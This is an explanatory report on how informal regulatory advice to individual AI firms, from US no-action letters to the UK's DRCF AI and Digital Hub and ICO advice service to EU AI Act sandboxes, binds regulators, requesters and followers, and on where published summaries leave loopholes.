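# How Informal Advice from AI Regulators to Single Firms Turns into General Rules

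## What is an informal determination, and in what sense could it bind?

An informal determination is a view that a regulator or its staff gives on the plans one firm has described, without making a formal rule or decision. US tax and securities regulators have given such views for decades. Data-protection, competition and financial regulators now also give them to firms that build or use AI. The answer goes to the firm that asked, but some regulators also publish a summary that leaves out the firm's name and confidential facts. Other firms can then act on the summary, although no regulator has looked at their own plans.

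Suppose a company wants to use software that scores job applications and rejects the low scorers. It does not know whether the law will treat these rejections as decisions by machine alone, which would bring extra duties, so it describes the tool to the data-protection regulator. It explains that a recruiter reads every application the software marks for rejection and overturns about one in ten. The regulator's staff reply that the tool looks acceptable on these facts. In a half-page summary published some months later, they write that a business may screen candidates with AI if a human reviews the outcome. A rival with similar software reads the summary. Its recruiter approves rejections several hundred at a time without opening the applications. Can the rival rely on the summary?

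The company that asked is the requester. The rival is a follower, meaning a firm that did not ask for advice but acts on the published version of advice given to another firm.

The nearest real parallel comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. For *Recruitment rewired*, ICO officials spoke to more than 30 employers who volunteered to describe their automated hiring, then published findings and expectations for everyone. The ICO was not ruling on any one firm's request. But its main finding, which is relevant to the invented rival, was that many employers probably make some hiring decisions with no meaningful human involvement, and so owe candidates more safeguards than they now provide.

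### The forms an answer can take

In the United States, ACUS's *Individualized Guidance* (2024) is a good starting point. It is a recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, and it covers written answers about how the law applies to a requester's specific circumstances. These vary a great deal. Some are signed letters on agency letterhead and others are the body of an email. Senior officials review some of them, while junior staff write others on their own. The main forms are these:

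- Informal advice is the loosest. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of four regulators, gave it to AI firms in a year-long pilot. One published answer, DRCF's *Regulatory Considerations for Building AI-Powered Accessible Digital Services* (2025), comes with the warning that it is "without prejudice to any future regulatory intervention".
- In a no-action letter, agency staff say they would not recommend enforcement if the requester does what it described. The best-known issuer is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).
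- An advisory opinion, or opinion letter, sets out how an agency reads the law on the requester's facts. At the Federal Election Commission, the commissioners themselves vote on it.
- A private letter ruling is a written answer from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that applies tax law to one taxpayer's stated facts.
- An exit report is a regulator's account of what it examined and learned when a firm leaves a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which the firm develops or tests a product for a limited time under supervision. Paul and Åm (2025), in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, studied the AI sandbox of Norway's data-protection authority, which had run 16 projects by the end of 2024. The authority marks its recommendations as "guidance only" in every exit report.

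All of these differ from a legislative rule, which a US agency must normally issue if it wants to bind the public, and only after publishing a proposal and taking comments. Guidance does not require these steps. As the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo describes it in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, the usual justification is that guidance leaves the agency free to decide the next case differently. The procedure matters to people outside the conversation. Job applicants could comment on a draft rule about hiring software, but they will probably never hear that an employer has written to the regulator about its own software. ACUS recommends that agencies consider inviting public participation before they answer if the answer is likely to affect other people significantly.

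### Four questions inside the word "binding"

Someone who calls an informal determination binding, or denies that it is, may have any of these questions in mind:

- Does it bind the regulator towards the requester?
- Does it bind the regulator towards followers?
- Do courts give it weight?
- Does the industry treat it as a rule?

An answer is "legally binding" here if a court would enforce it against the regulator, the firm or both. It is binding in practice if no court would enforce it but firms follow it because departing from it is costly or risky.

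Staff of the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), issue three kinds of letter under one rule, eCFR's *Requests for exemptive, no-action and interpretative letters*. The rule specifies whom each letter binds and who may rely on it, which means acting on it in the belief that the regulator will honour it. An exemptive letter, in which staff use delegated power to lift a specific requirement, binds the whole Commission, but only the letter's beneficiary may rely on it. A no-action letter binds only the division that issued it, and again only the beneficiary may rely on it. An interpretative letter also binds only the issuing division, but other firms may rely on it too. Firms other than the beneficiary can therefore rely only on interpretative letters, which do not bind the whole Commission.

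Other agencies have different rules about who may rely on their advice. Shalini Bhargava Ray, the law professor whose study ACUS commissioned, compares several in The Regulatory Review's *Promoting Consistency and Transparency in Individualized Guidance*. Only the taxpayer who requested an IRS ruling can rely on it. An opinion letter from the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division protects any similarly situated person who relies on it in good faith. The SEC falls between the two. According to the SEC's *No Action Letters*, staff "may permit" other parties to rely on a letter in some cases, if their facts are substantially similar, and staff reserve the right to change their position later.

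In the United States, there is a legal obstacle to promising the same treatment to other firms that follow the advice. The Food and Drug Administration once published levels of food contamination below which it would not bring enforcement actions. In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington struck the guidance down because the agency had bound itself without hearing from consumers. Parrillo reports that agencies have often reacted to rulings like this by adding stronger disclaimers, while still expecting firms to use the guidance. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told him that her agency uses "weaselly words" such as "highly likely". A disclaimer in a US document is therefore poor evidence of how the agency will behave, since the agency may need it to keep the document lawful.

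Courts have mostly given no-action letters little formal weight. In 2015 a federal appeals court described them as informal staff views rather than decisions on the merits. A case about PredictIt, a market where people trade on election results, has cast doubt on this approach. In 2014 CFTC staff gave PredictIt a no-action letter on several conditions, including that it stay small and not-for-profit and limit each contract to 5,000 traders. Eight years later the staff withdrew the letter, saying that PredictIt had broken the conditions but not which ones, and ordered the market to close out its positions. In *Clarke v. CFTC* (2023) another appeals court held that the withdrawal was probably a final agency action, meaning one that a court can review. The judges cited the CFTC's own wording, under which the beneficiary "may rely" on the letter.

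One judge in the majority conceded that no appeals court had gone this far before. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, argues that the court got it wrong because the same rule says the letter binds only the issuing division, not the Commission. The objection looks strong on the text of the rule. But *Clarke* decided only whether a court may examine the withdrawal of a letter. It did not give PredictIt a right to keep the letter, or give followers any rights. Whether a firm can hold a regulator to its advice depends on the general law of reliance, including estoppel, which bars a party from going back on a statement that another has relied on.

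Firms can treat informal advice as far more binding than the law does. Parrillo interviewed 135 people from agencies, companies and NGOs across eight regulatory fields, and the SEC is his clearest example of an agency whose advice has little legal force but is dependable in practice. Citing earlier work by the securities scholar Donna Nagy, he reports that the SEC appears never to have taken action against a recipient who followed a no-action letter in good faith, and that many securities lawyers treat the letters as "de facto law". One interviewee knew of no letter that the SEC had failed to honour, but added that the agency might argue aggressively that a letter did not fit the facts. A firm that relies on a letter written to another firm is therefore more exposed than the one that requested it, because its facts are never quite the same. EPA guidance is slightly less dependable in practice,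 and one company lawyer put the protection it gives at 98% and "not 100%".

Parrillo found that firms face strong pressure to follow guidance when they need an agency's approval in advance or deal with the same officials year after year. He found the pressure weak in, for example, the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection work and workplace-safety regulation of smaller employers. His interviews mostly concern general guidance in older fields, so they do not establish how AI firms will behave. But they suggest that the pressure on AI firms may depend on whether a regulator has leverage over the firms that read its summaries.

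Hiring already provides a small example. The ICO described its findings as the product of voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation". DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, turns the findings into a list of things employers must and should do. Some of the musts restate existing legal duties, such as letting candidates contest a decision. But the briefing also says employers should question software developers about bias testing before they buy, where the ICO had spoken of expanding good practice. An employer who works through the list will probably not ask which items a court would enforce.

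The table sets the forms against the four questions, with an ordinary rule for comparison.

| Form | Binds the regulator towards the requester? | Towards followers? | Weight in court | Does industry treat it as a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule made after public comment | Yes | Yes | Force of law | Yes |
| Informal AI advice (UK) | No | No | Depends on the general law of reliance | Too early to tell, with eight summaries published |
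| Sandbox exit report (Norway) | No | No | Depends on the general law of reliance | The authority hopes that others will learn from it |
| No-action letter (SEC) | Not in law, but very largely in practice | Sometimes, if staff allow it and the facts are substantially similar | Little | Yes, for many securities lawyers |
| No-action letter (CFTC) | Only the issuing division | No | Little; withdrawal open to review in one circuit | Partly: new requesters must cite earlier letters |
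| Opinion letter (Labor Department) | Yes, for good-faith reliance | Yes, if similarly situated | The law protects good-faith reliance | Others can safely plan around it |
| Private letter ruling (IRS) | Yes, the requester may rely on it | No | A statute bars its use as precedent | Followers act at their own risk |

### Reliable norms and loopholes

A firm can plan around a published summary of advice given to another firm if it can learn which facts mattered, will get the same treatment on the same facts, and will get a warning before the regulator changes its position. A summary that meets these conditions is a reliable norm, regardless of its legal label.

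The facts come first because everything else depends on them. ACUS suggests that a third party's right to rely on an answer might depend on how similar its circumstances are to the requester's, and nobody can judge similarity from a text that leaves out the deciding fact. In the invented case, that fact is what the recruiter does before approving a rejection. A summary can include the deciding fact, as the DRCF answer does, and a competitor can then check its own product against it. In that answer, the ICO told an anonymised "Business H" that it needs an additional legal ground if it records that a user has dyslexia, because this is health data, but not if it merely offers dyslexia-friendly formatting and stores nothing about the user's condition.

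Equal treatment requires a regulator to remember what it has told people. ACUS recommends that agencies keep past answers where staff can find them when a similar question arrives. The CFTC makes requesters do part of this work by citing earlier public letters on similar facts, including unfavourable ones. But a good archive may not help a firm that never asked. *The New Frontier of Guidance Reviewability* imagines two companies with identical futures markets, only one of which requests a no-action letter. The other company cannot rely on the staff's promise to the first. This is a fair reading of the CFTC's rule, and it means a regulator could publish every relevant fact and still owe no equal treatment to firms that follow advice given to others. Those firms would have to look at how the regulator behaves in practice.

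ACUS asks agencies to mark a modified or withdrawn answer as such on the document itself and to direct readers to any replacement. This helps a reader who returns to the page, but only after the position has changed. A follower that has built a product needs advance notice, or at least an assurance that the regulator will not punish what it did under the old answer. ACUS partly addresses this by recommending that, where appropriate, agencies reduce penalties for people who acted in line with an answer, or take enforcement action only over their future conduct.

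A summary creates a loophole if a firm can satisfy its wording without the safeguard that made the original plan acceptable. The rival in the invented case satisfies the wording about human review by having a person click a button, but the regulator approved a process in which someone read the applications and sometimes disagreed with the software. Sloppy drafting could produce this gap, and so could confidentiality, if the requester wants to keep competitors from learning how its review works.

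Reliability does not solve this problem and can make it worse. If the regulator honours the half page for everyone who fits its wording and promises notice before any change, it protects the rival's batch approvals as firmly as the requester's careful ones. A regulator can also make the opposite mistake and publish something so general that nobody could exploit it or use it to plan.

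## What does an AI advice service tell firms, and what does it publish?

The DRCF piloted its AI and Digital Hub from April 2024 to March 2025. Its four members gave firms free advice through the Hub: the ICO, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). A firm could apply if its product used AI or other digital technology, was new in some way, offered a public benefit and raised questions for at least two of the four. Most applicants were small or micro businesses, and most asked about AI.

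DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), the regulators' own account of the trial, reports that the Hub received 30 applications. Nine firms got a full response and 11 got partial help. The rest did not meet the entry criteria or went no further for other reasons, such as not replying. The Hub published eight anonymised case studies, so it has not published its answers to at least 12 of the 20 firms it helped.

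DRCF's *Case Studies* lists the eight businesses by letter, from A to H. Business A connects small companies with suppliers of large AI models. Business D runs a forum where people with health problems compare experiences. Business F is building a platform where adults can share intimate images, and asked how to check users' ages. Business H makes accessibility tools.

### From application to case study

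Business E sells software to financial advisers. The software takes notes in client meetings, updates client records and drafts documents such as suitability letters, in which an adviser explains why a recommendation fits the client. The firm wanted to know whether it needed the FCA's permission to operate (authorisation) and what data-protection law required of it.

Applicants had to describe the product, show that it met the entry criteria and explain the regulatory problem. A project group of policy and legal specialists from the four regulators then worked on the question with the firm. This took time because some applicants did not know enough about the rules to ask a useful question. One regulator led the drafting of each answer, but every regulator involved had to approve it through its own internal procedure. A board made up of directors from the four regulators met every fortnight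 to keep disagreements from stalling the work.

The Hub aimed to answer within eight weeks but took between 93 and 169 days, so even the quickest answer was more than five weeks late. Business E got its answer on 14 January 2025, so it had probably started waiting between late July and mid-October 2024. The DRCF attributes the delays to policy that regulators were still writing, scheduling problems, rewording questions and differences in sign-off.

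Under the DRCF's May 2024 conditions of participation, a firm then had five working days to mark anything confidential in the advice and explain why. The Hub had to consult the firm about the case study, but the conditions gave the firm no veto over publication. The firm's involvement ended as soon as it received the advice, so the Hub had no later stage for checking whether the product still matched the description.

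DRCF published its advice to Business E as *FCA Authorisation and Data Protection Considerations for Firms using AI* (2025). Most of its 14 pages are the advice itself with the confidential parts removed, preceded by some disclaimers and a short summary. Other firms therefore get much more than the half page in the invented hiring example.

### What the trial cost and what the evaluators found

The trial cost £1,269,248, with £256,009 spent on setting it up and £1,013,239 on running it for a year. About four-fifths of the running cost went on staff. The whole sum works out at about £63,500 for each of the 20 firms helped, or about £158,700 for each case study. A permanent service would pay the set-up cost only once. Excluding that cost, the figures fall to about £50,700 per firm, or £126,700 per case study.

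Whether £158,700 is a lot to pay for a case study depends mostly on how many other firms use it. The DRCF reports that the case studies reached additional businesses but doesn't say how many. Its audience figures cover the marketing campaign, which produced 3.1 million impressions on LinkedIn and a 197% rise in web searches for the Hub.

The DRCF commissioned an outside evaluation from the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services (CSES). CSES drew on interviews, documents and feedback from the people involved. Firms told CSES that they understood their obligations better, made decisions with more confidence and saved time and money. One had made the UK a priority market after getting its advice. Another said it would otherwise have launched without knowing which rules applied. CSES also approved of how the four regulators ran the project together, but found that some firms had expected faster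 answers and that the Hub should have started promoting itself earlier.

This is reasonable evidence that the firms found the advice useful, but much weaker evidence that the advice improved compliance, since it comes from what participants said about a free service. There is no evidence for followers, because the DRCF reports no test of whether firms that read a case study complied better than firms that did not. CSES would have struggled to run one, because the first case studies came out only in February 2025, near the end of the trial.

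### Two case studies, sorted by what they contain

A case study's value to a follower depends on how much of its content is unavailable elsewhere. The table sorts the main statements in two case studies, the one for Business E and the DRCF answer for Business H on accessibility tools. Both use two terms from data-protection law. A controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is one that handles the data on a controller's instructions.

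| Kind of statement | Business E: AI for financial advisers | Business H: accessibility tools | Use to a follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated law | FCA guidance on which activities need authorisation; the duties that apply to automated decisions | The ban on unfair commercial practices; the need for a lawful basis to use personal data | Finding the relevant rules faster |
| Interpretation | A supplier that only follows clients' instructions is likely to be a processor | Consumer law can reach a software supplier that never deals with consumers | Checking its own product |
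| Facts about the firm | Takes notes, drafts documents, updates client records | Translates text, offers dyslexia-friendly formatting, answers questions through an avatar | Judging roughly how similar it is |

The FCA's part of the Business E answer almost entirely restates existing law. Only one of its twelve numbered paragraphs gives a view of the firm's own position, stating that there is "a possibility" that its activities need authorisation. The rest quotes or links to the FCA's existing handbook. Under one quoted passage, which would interest any firm with similar software, a program that produces signals to buy, sell or hold a particular investment generally counts as giving advice, unless the user controls the settings so closely that the signals are the user's own. But the FCA did not apply the passage to Business E, and told the firm several times to decide for itself.

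A competitor therefore learns which pages of the handbook to read, but not whether Business E needed authorisation, which was Business E's first question. Knowing which pages to read is still of some use to a small company without a lawyer.

The ICO thought that Business E was probably a processor if it only followed its clients' instructions, even if it made some technical choices itself. But if it fine-tuned its AI, training it further on those clients' personal data, it might become a joint controller and share responsibility with them.

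The ICO also explained when a human check is good enough to stop a decision from counting as fully automated. The person should assess the outcome after the software has produced it, so having someone type in the data is not enough. Asking a qualified adviser about a recommendation that looks unsuitable would probably qualify. The rival's batch approvals in the invented hiring case would fail this test, and if the rival had read the text, it could not easily claim to have misunderstood.

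The facts about Business E are less complete. The FCA considered the firm's "current and proposed" activities, but the published description covers only what the software can do now. The ICO mentions "your chatbot", which the description does not include. The chatbot may be a proposed feature, or the ICO may have used the word loosely. Readers cannot tell which, and the difference could matter to them because a chatbot that makes recommendations is closer to regulated advice than a program that takes notes.

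The answer to Business H is more useful to a follower. The CMA expects that it and the courts will read consumer law broadly enough to cover a company whose software helps other businesses sell to the public. It said such a supplier should look for ways its product could harm consumers, and tell its business customers enough about how the product performs for them to meet their own duties. It added that software designed to give consumers incomplete answers could itself break the law. The CMA had already said publicly, in a report on AI models, that consumer law can apply to model suppliers. But the new law on unfair practices had come into force only four days before the advice, so the case study gives suppliers an early view of how the CMA would apply it.

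The ICO said that if Business H expanded into financial information, its tools might nudge users towards a particular loan. The firm would then have to assess whether that influence amounted to an automated decision with a significant effect on the user. The ICO did not answer that question itself. Many AI products influence people's choices without formally deciding anything, so a definite answer would have mattered to many companies.

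The most useful statements in both case studies are conditional. For example, the ICO's advice on dyslexia depends on whether the firm records the user's condition. Such statements work as general guidance, even though each began as an answer to one firm's question.

Published case studies can still leave gaps. Suppose a company stores no diagnosis but saves each user's preference for dyslexia-friendly formatting. It could argue that it has recorded only a display setting, while a regulator could reply that the setting reveals the condition. The case study does not settle the point, so a company that wanted to avoid the extra duties could use the ICO's wording to defend a design the ICO may not have had in mind.

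Neither answer confirms that the firm's product is acceptable. This limits loopholes, because a follower has no approval that it could stretch to cover its own product. It also means the Hub mostly did not give the kind of answer that makes no-action letters valuable.

### Advice for one firm, published for everyone

DRCF (2025) described the first case studies as a "valuable reference resource" that would let more businesses benefit from the advice. Under the DRCF's conditions of participation, however, the advice applies directly only to the firm that asked, on the facts it gave and at the time it asked. The advice does not bind any court or set a precedent for one. Each regulator may still change its view and take enforcement action, including against the firm it advised. The firm may not share the advice without permission, except with its lawyers and auditors, and may not suggest that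 the regulators have approved its product.

As a result, Business E may not show its advice to a bank considering the software, but the bank can download most of the same text with the name removed. The ban makes sense if the aim is to stop firms from using the advice as a seal of approval, and removing the name prevents them from using the published version that way.

The terms are harder to reconcile with the idea that followers can plan around a case study. The US schemes described earlier usually give the requester some protection but differ on whether to extend it to others. The Hub's terms promise no protection to anyone, including the requester. The requester's advantages over a follower are practical. It could discuss its question with officials and knows all the facts behind the answer, while a follower has only the text.

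Firms that follow the published advice also have to watch for changes themselves, because nobody has undertaken to tell them when it is no longer correct. Every page of the two case studies carries the date of the advice and a reminder to check the regulators' websites for later developments. In April 2025, for example, the FCA referred Business H to proposals for a new kind of financial guidance, with draft rules due by the middle of that year. Anyone reading the case study a few months later would have had to look up what had happened to the proposals.

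There is little sign so far that the industry treats the case studies as rules. Freshfields' *Turning regulatory clarity into a competitive edge* (2025), a law firm's briefing on the trial, names the subjects of three of them but does not draw a requirement from any. Its advice is to work out early which regulators a product will involve. DLA Piper, by contrast, turned the ICO's findings on recruitment into a checklist. Two briefings are limited evidence, but the difference is unsurprising, because the ICO used the recruitment findings to tell a whole industry what it wanted, which the Hub did not do in most of its answers.

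### The data-protection regulator's own service

The ICO also runs its own advice service for organisations with new uses of personal data. According to the ICO's *Innovation advice service*, it aims to reply within 10 to 15 working days of agreeing on the question. It accepts only specific questions. For example, a company may ask whether consent is a suitable legal basis for taking school lunch payments by biometric scan, but not what the ICO's "position" on such a system is. The ICO may prioritise questions whose answers could help many other organisations, and it promises to publish all of them in anonymised form.

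The ICO's *Previously asked questions* contains answers from its advice service. Most entries have a few lines of context, an answer and a list of next steps, and some of the answers are blunter than the Hub's. One organisation wanted to put AI cameras in care-home bedrooms to detect falls, with the residents' consent. The ICO replied that explicit consent was unlikely to be appropriate because of the imbalance of power between the home and its residents. It added that staff and visitors would also have to agree, and that those who refused might be unable to work or visit. If the home could reasonably detect falls in a less intrusive way, it would have no lawful basis for the cameras. Another firm can learn a lot from this entry in a minute or two, including what would change the answer.

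Several entries cover the question that Business E later brought to the Hub. One concerns a company that transcribes its clients' phone calls, which is similar to taking notes in their meetings. The ICO thought that the client would probably be the controller for the service itself, but that the company would be the controller for any information it received to train its AI model. The page's latest listed update is from April 2024, nine months before Business E got its advice, so on this point the Hub told Business E roughly what the ICO had already published.

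But the answers do not fully match. In another entry, a supplier that trains its model on a client's data becomes a separate controller if the client is not involved in the training. The advice to Business E suggests joint control, particularly if clients "contribute to or benefit from" the tool's development. Nearly every client benefits when a supplier improves its software, so the two texts could lead a reader to different conclusions about who is responsible for the training data. They may be consistent, since the ICO said only that fine-tuning "could indicate" joint control and stressed that each case depends on its circumstances. Still, a firm that reads both will learn that training on clients' data brings a controller's duties, but it will be unclear who shares them.

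ICO's *Innovation Advice* sets out terms for this service that are as guarded as the Hub's. The feedback is only for the organisation that asked, which must not share it without permission, and the ICO can still take enforcement action. Only the ICO and that organisation have rights under the terms. However, the ICO may use anonymised information from the exchange, including confidential information, to write guidance for the public.

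The ICO promised to publish everything, but the page lists no update after April 2024. Either the service has had no new questions since then or the ICO has stopped adding them to the page. The page also carries a notice that the guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025. The notice doesn't list which answers may change.

### What has followed the Hub

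CSES recommended keeping the Hub and expanding it modestly, with a quicker route for simple questions. It thought the best value would come from combining the advice service with other formats, such as "regulatory sprints", in which regulators and firms work through a problem together over a short period. The DRCF launched a successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, in October 2025. It began with agentic AI, meaning systems that can make decisions and take actions without a person prompting each one.

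The new Hub has so far produced a different kind of document, one that offers general lessons. DRCF (2026) describes a call for views, a webinar, policy sessions and two roundtables, in London and Edinburgh, followed by eight lessons. Many of the lessons report what firms said they wanted, such as consistent standards across regulators. One describes the design idea that an AI agent's authority should expire when it finishes its task, for example when a user who asked it to find a mortgage has secured one. The DRCF had said that the new model would continue to offer informal advice, but its account of the first six months does not mention an answer to any single firm. The ICO is also working on general documents. In May, ICO (2026) announced plans for a code of practice on AI and separate guidance on agentic AI.

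Advice to single firms has continued in another scheme, the government's advisory AI Growth Lab, which starts with legal services. *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* announced the scheme in June 2026. The ICO and three regulators of legal services help firms understand how existing rules apply to their AI products. MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026) reported that the first group would have 10 to 12 participants and run for up to nine months. Applications closed in September, and selection was due by the end of October. *Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services* (2026), from the SRA, the solicitors' regulator, says that other sectors will follow.

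The Lab gives participants no more protection than the Hub did. Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications* quotes the Ministry of Justice as saying it cannot change legislation or create exemptions. The government's listing for applicants, Find Grant's *AI Growth Lab*, also rules out a "safe harbour or letters of comfort". A safe harbour protects firms that meet set conditions, and a letter of comfort reassures one firm that the regulator does not intend to act against it.

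The launch announcement does not promise to publish the advice that participants receive. For now, other firms have *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab*, which the government issued before anyone had taken part. One of its three cases is a real company, Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts and which the solicitors' regulator had already authorised. The document describes some of the safeguards in place. A regulated solicitor supervises the service and is accountable for it, users are told about its limits, and the regulator monitors how the AI tool works in practice. The other two cases are hypothetical. In one, a law firm asks what it must do before it trains an AI system on its clients' files. The regulators discuss the plan with the firm, which becomes more confident, but the document does not give their answer.

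## What legal weight does EU law give to advice from an AI sandbox?

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, bars authorities from fining a firm under the Act if the firm is in an AI regulatory sandbox and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The UK's advice services promise no protection, even to a firm that does exactly what the regulators suggested. The sandbox guidance is still informal, but a court could enforce the ban on fines. The ban protects only the firm in the sandbox, and probably only for what it does there.

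Article 57 of the Act sets out what a sandbox does and what participants get. Its current wording, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, includes amendments from July 2026. The Act also requires the European Commission to add detailed common rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, their purpose is to avoid "fragmentation across the Union".

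The Commission adopted these rules on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian register of EU law, reproduces the recitals, the numbered statements of reasons at the start of a regulation. Courts use recitals to interpret the rules, but recitals do not create duties. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a December 2025 draft, describes in more detail the documents that a firm would receive.

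### From the plan to the exit report

Suppose the maker of the hiring software in the invented example wants to sell it in the EU. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, gives software that filters job applications as an example of a high-risk system. The maker must therefore complete a conformity assessment before it sells the software. This means showing that the product meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity. The maker is unsure how much human review the Act demands, so it applies to a sandbox. If the authority accepts it, the process has four steps:

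1. The maker and the authority agree on a sandbox plan. Under the draft, the plan had to give an end date, the aims of the project and the legal requirements it would cover, along with any safeguards it needed against serious incidents.
2. The maker develops and tests its software under supervision, sometimes in real-world conditions. The authority explains what it expects and how to meet the Act's requirements. It can stop the project if there is a significant risk that nobody can reduce.
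3. If the maker asks for it, the authority provides written proof of the activities that the maker successfully carried out. Under the draft, the proof had to list the types of activity and the legal requirements that the authority had evaluated, and say whether the maker had completed the project.
4. The authority also provides an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The draft required it to describe the main regulatory questions and how they were resolved, and to record any serious incidents. The authority had two months to deliver it.

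Under the draft, the authority could state in the written proof that it had evaluated the software's human oversight without saying whether the oversight was good enough. A firm that wanted the authority's view would have to look in the exit report.

Sandboxes are for providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and for prospective providers. An employer that only uses the software is a deployer. Under the draft, deployers could join a provider's application as partners but could not apply alone, so an employer with the question in the invented example would need its software supplier to apply.

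### How much the written proof and exit report count

Independent organisations called notified bodies may later assess the software's conformity, and market surveillance authorities may examine it once it is on sale. Both must take the written proof and the exit report "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent".

The Act doesn't define either phrase. An assessor would clearly break the rule by refusing to read the exit report, but probably not by reading it, giving reasons for doubting the test results and asking for new tests. So the maker can expect assessors to consider its documents, and perhaps to avoid repeating some work, but it can't count on a favourable result.

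According to the recitals of the final regulation, leaving a sandbox does not count as approval to sell the product and gives no presumption of conformity, which is a legal assumption that the product meets the Act. A provider can get this presumption by applying harmonised standards, which are technical standards written to match the law's requirements. Ahern expects some firms to prefer this route because a sandbox takes effort and gives them less at the end.

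Ahern sets out the arguments for and against giving firms a presumption of conformity when they successfully exit a sandbox. A presumption would spare firms from proving the same thing twice, and she cites Novelli and colleagues, who think it would help to make conformity assessments "genuinely simplified and accelerated". However, critics of financial-technology sandboxes worry that taking part makes a product look safer than it is, which they call risk-washing. A presumption would also limit what notified bodies could decide for themselves, and the Act protects their independence.

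The case against a general presumption seems stronger, because a sandbox project may cover only some of the Act's requirements. If the authority examined the hiring software's human oversight but not its cybersecurity, a presumption that the software met the whole Act would include cybersecurity, which nobody had checked. A presumption limited to the requirements the authority had tested would be easier to defend. It would also require a more informative document than the draft's written proof, which did not have to include a verdict on each requirement.

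Luxembourg may offer something in between. Ahern quotes a description of its planned sandbox as giving "an assurance of compliance" but no certification, with notified bodies providing "the stamp". She considers this a pragmatic workaround. But the assurance cannot bind a notified body, and under the recitals, leaving a sandbox is not an approval, so the assurance may amount to no more than a favourable exit report. Customers who hear the phrase from a salesperson could easily think it means more than that.

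### The exemption from fines

Article 57(12) gives a participant its strongest protection. If the firm follows its sandbox plan, observes the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities may not impose administrative fines on it for infringing the Act. Suppose the authority tells the maker of the hiring software that a recruiter should read every application marked for rejection, and the maker tests the software on that basis. If the Act turns out to require more, the maker has still broken the law but does not pay a fine.

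The text refers to "the authorities", not just the one that gave the guidance, so on its face it also stops authorities in other member states from fining the firm under the Act. The CFTC's no-action letters are weaker in this respect because they bind only the division that issued them.

The protection from administrative fines extends to another law if the authority responsible for that law was actively involved in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. The Act requires the data-protection authority to take part when a sandbox project uses personal data, so the maker of the hiring software could also be safe from data-protection fines. A consumer authority that had played no part could still fine the maker.

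It is less clear which participants the exemption covers. The sentence that creates it mentions only "prospective providers", while the sentence before it, on liability for damage, mentions both providers and prospective providers. The draft admitted firms whose product was already on the market if they planned to modify it substantially. On a literal reading, such a firm is already a provider and can be fined, though it could argue that it is only a prospective provider of the modified version. Ahern describes the exemption as covering good-faith participants in general, which fits its purpose better. Even so, a firm with a product already on sale should ask the authority to confirm this before entering the sandbox. The exemption doesn't mention deployers, so an employer that joins the project as a partner should not assume it shares the maker's protection.

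Every firm in a sandbox must still compensate third parties for damage that its experiments cause. If the hiring software wrongly rejected real candidates during a test, they could sue under whatever liability law applied. The authorities also keep their powers to supervise the firm and order corrections. The Act requires them to use their discretion to support innovation, but Ahern warns that this gives firms no guarantee.

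Ahern thinks the Act itself also continues to apply in a sandbox. She admits that the text could be clearer, since many of its duties concern products on the market and a sandbox comes before that stage. But she points to the exemption from fines, which participants would have little need for if they could not infringe the Act. Testing in real-world conditions is different, because the Act does not count it as putting a system on the market.

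Other kinds of sandbox can give firms more relief than an AI sandbox. On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes of all kinds, which allows for temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). Divissenko, in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026), sees the proposal behind it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The recommendation is not binding, and the AI Act's exemption from fines still does not exempt firms from the rules.

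Article 57(12) does not say how long the protection lasts. It refers to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation, which both concern the firm's time in the sandbox, so the most natural reading is that it covers only infringements during that time. On that reading, a firm that sells its product for years afterwards in line with the guidance would have only its exit report to show an authority. This matters because most of the firm's sales, and most of its chances to break the law, come after it leaves.

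A rival that reads the maker's exit report and copies its design gets nothing from the exemption, because it has no sandbox plan, has accepted no terms and has received no guidance of its own. The Act also does not tell assessors to give the rival credit for another firm's report. The rival could still use the report as an argument, and the EU doctrine of legitimate expectations, which can protect people who rely on an authority's assurances, might help in some cases. The rival may also ask an authority its own question through a planned EU website, but the Act describes the guidance available there as non-binding.

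There is a good reason to withhold the exemption from firms that copy a participant. The participant must follow the guidance in good faith under the authority's supervision, but nobody would check whether the rival's recruiter still approved rejections in batches.

### What other firms may read

Followers can learn from a sandbox only if someone publishes the results. The table compares the rules in the Act, the draft and the recitals of the final regulation.

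| Document | AI Act, Article 57 | December 2025 draft | Recitals of the final regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exit report | May be public if the firm and the authority both explicitly agree | Authority must publish it if the firm agrees | Should be in an official EU language "whenever" it is published |
| Key findings from the exit report | No separate rule | Authority may publish findings that are not confidential | No separate power mentioned |
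| Annual report on the sandbox | Authority must publish the report or an abstract | Authority must publish the report | Not mentioned |

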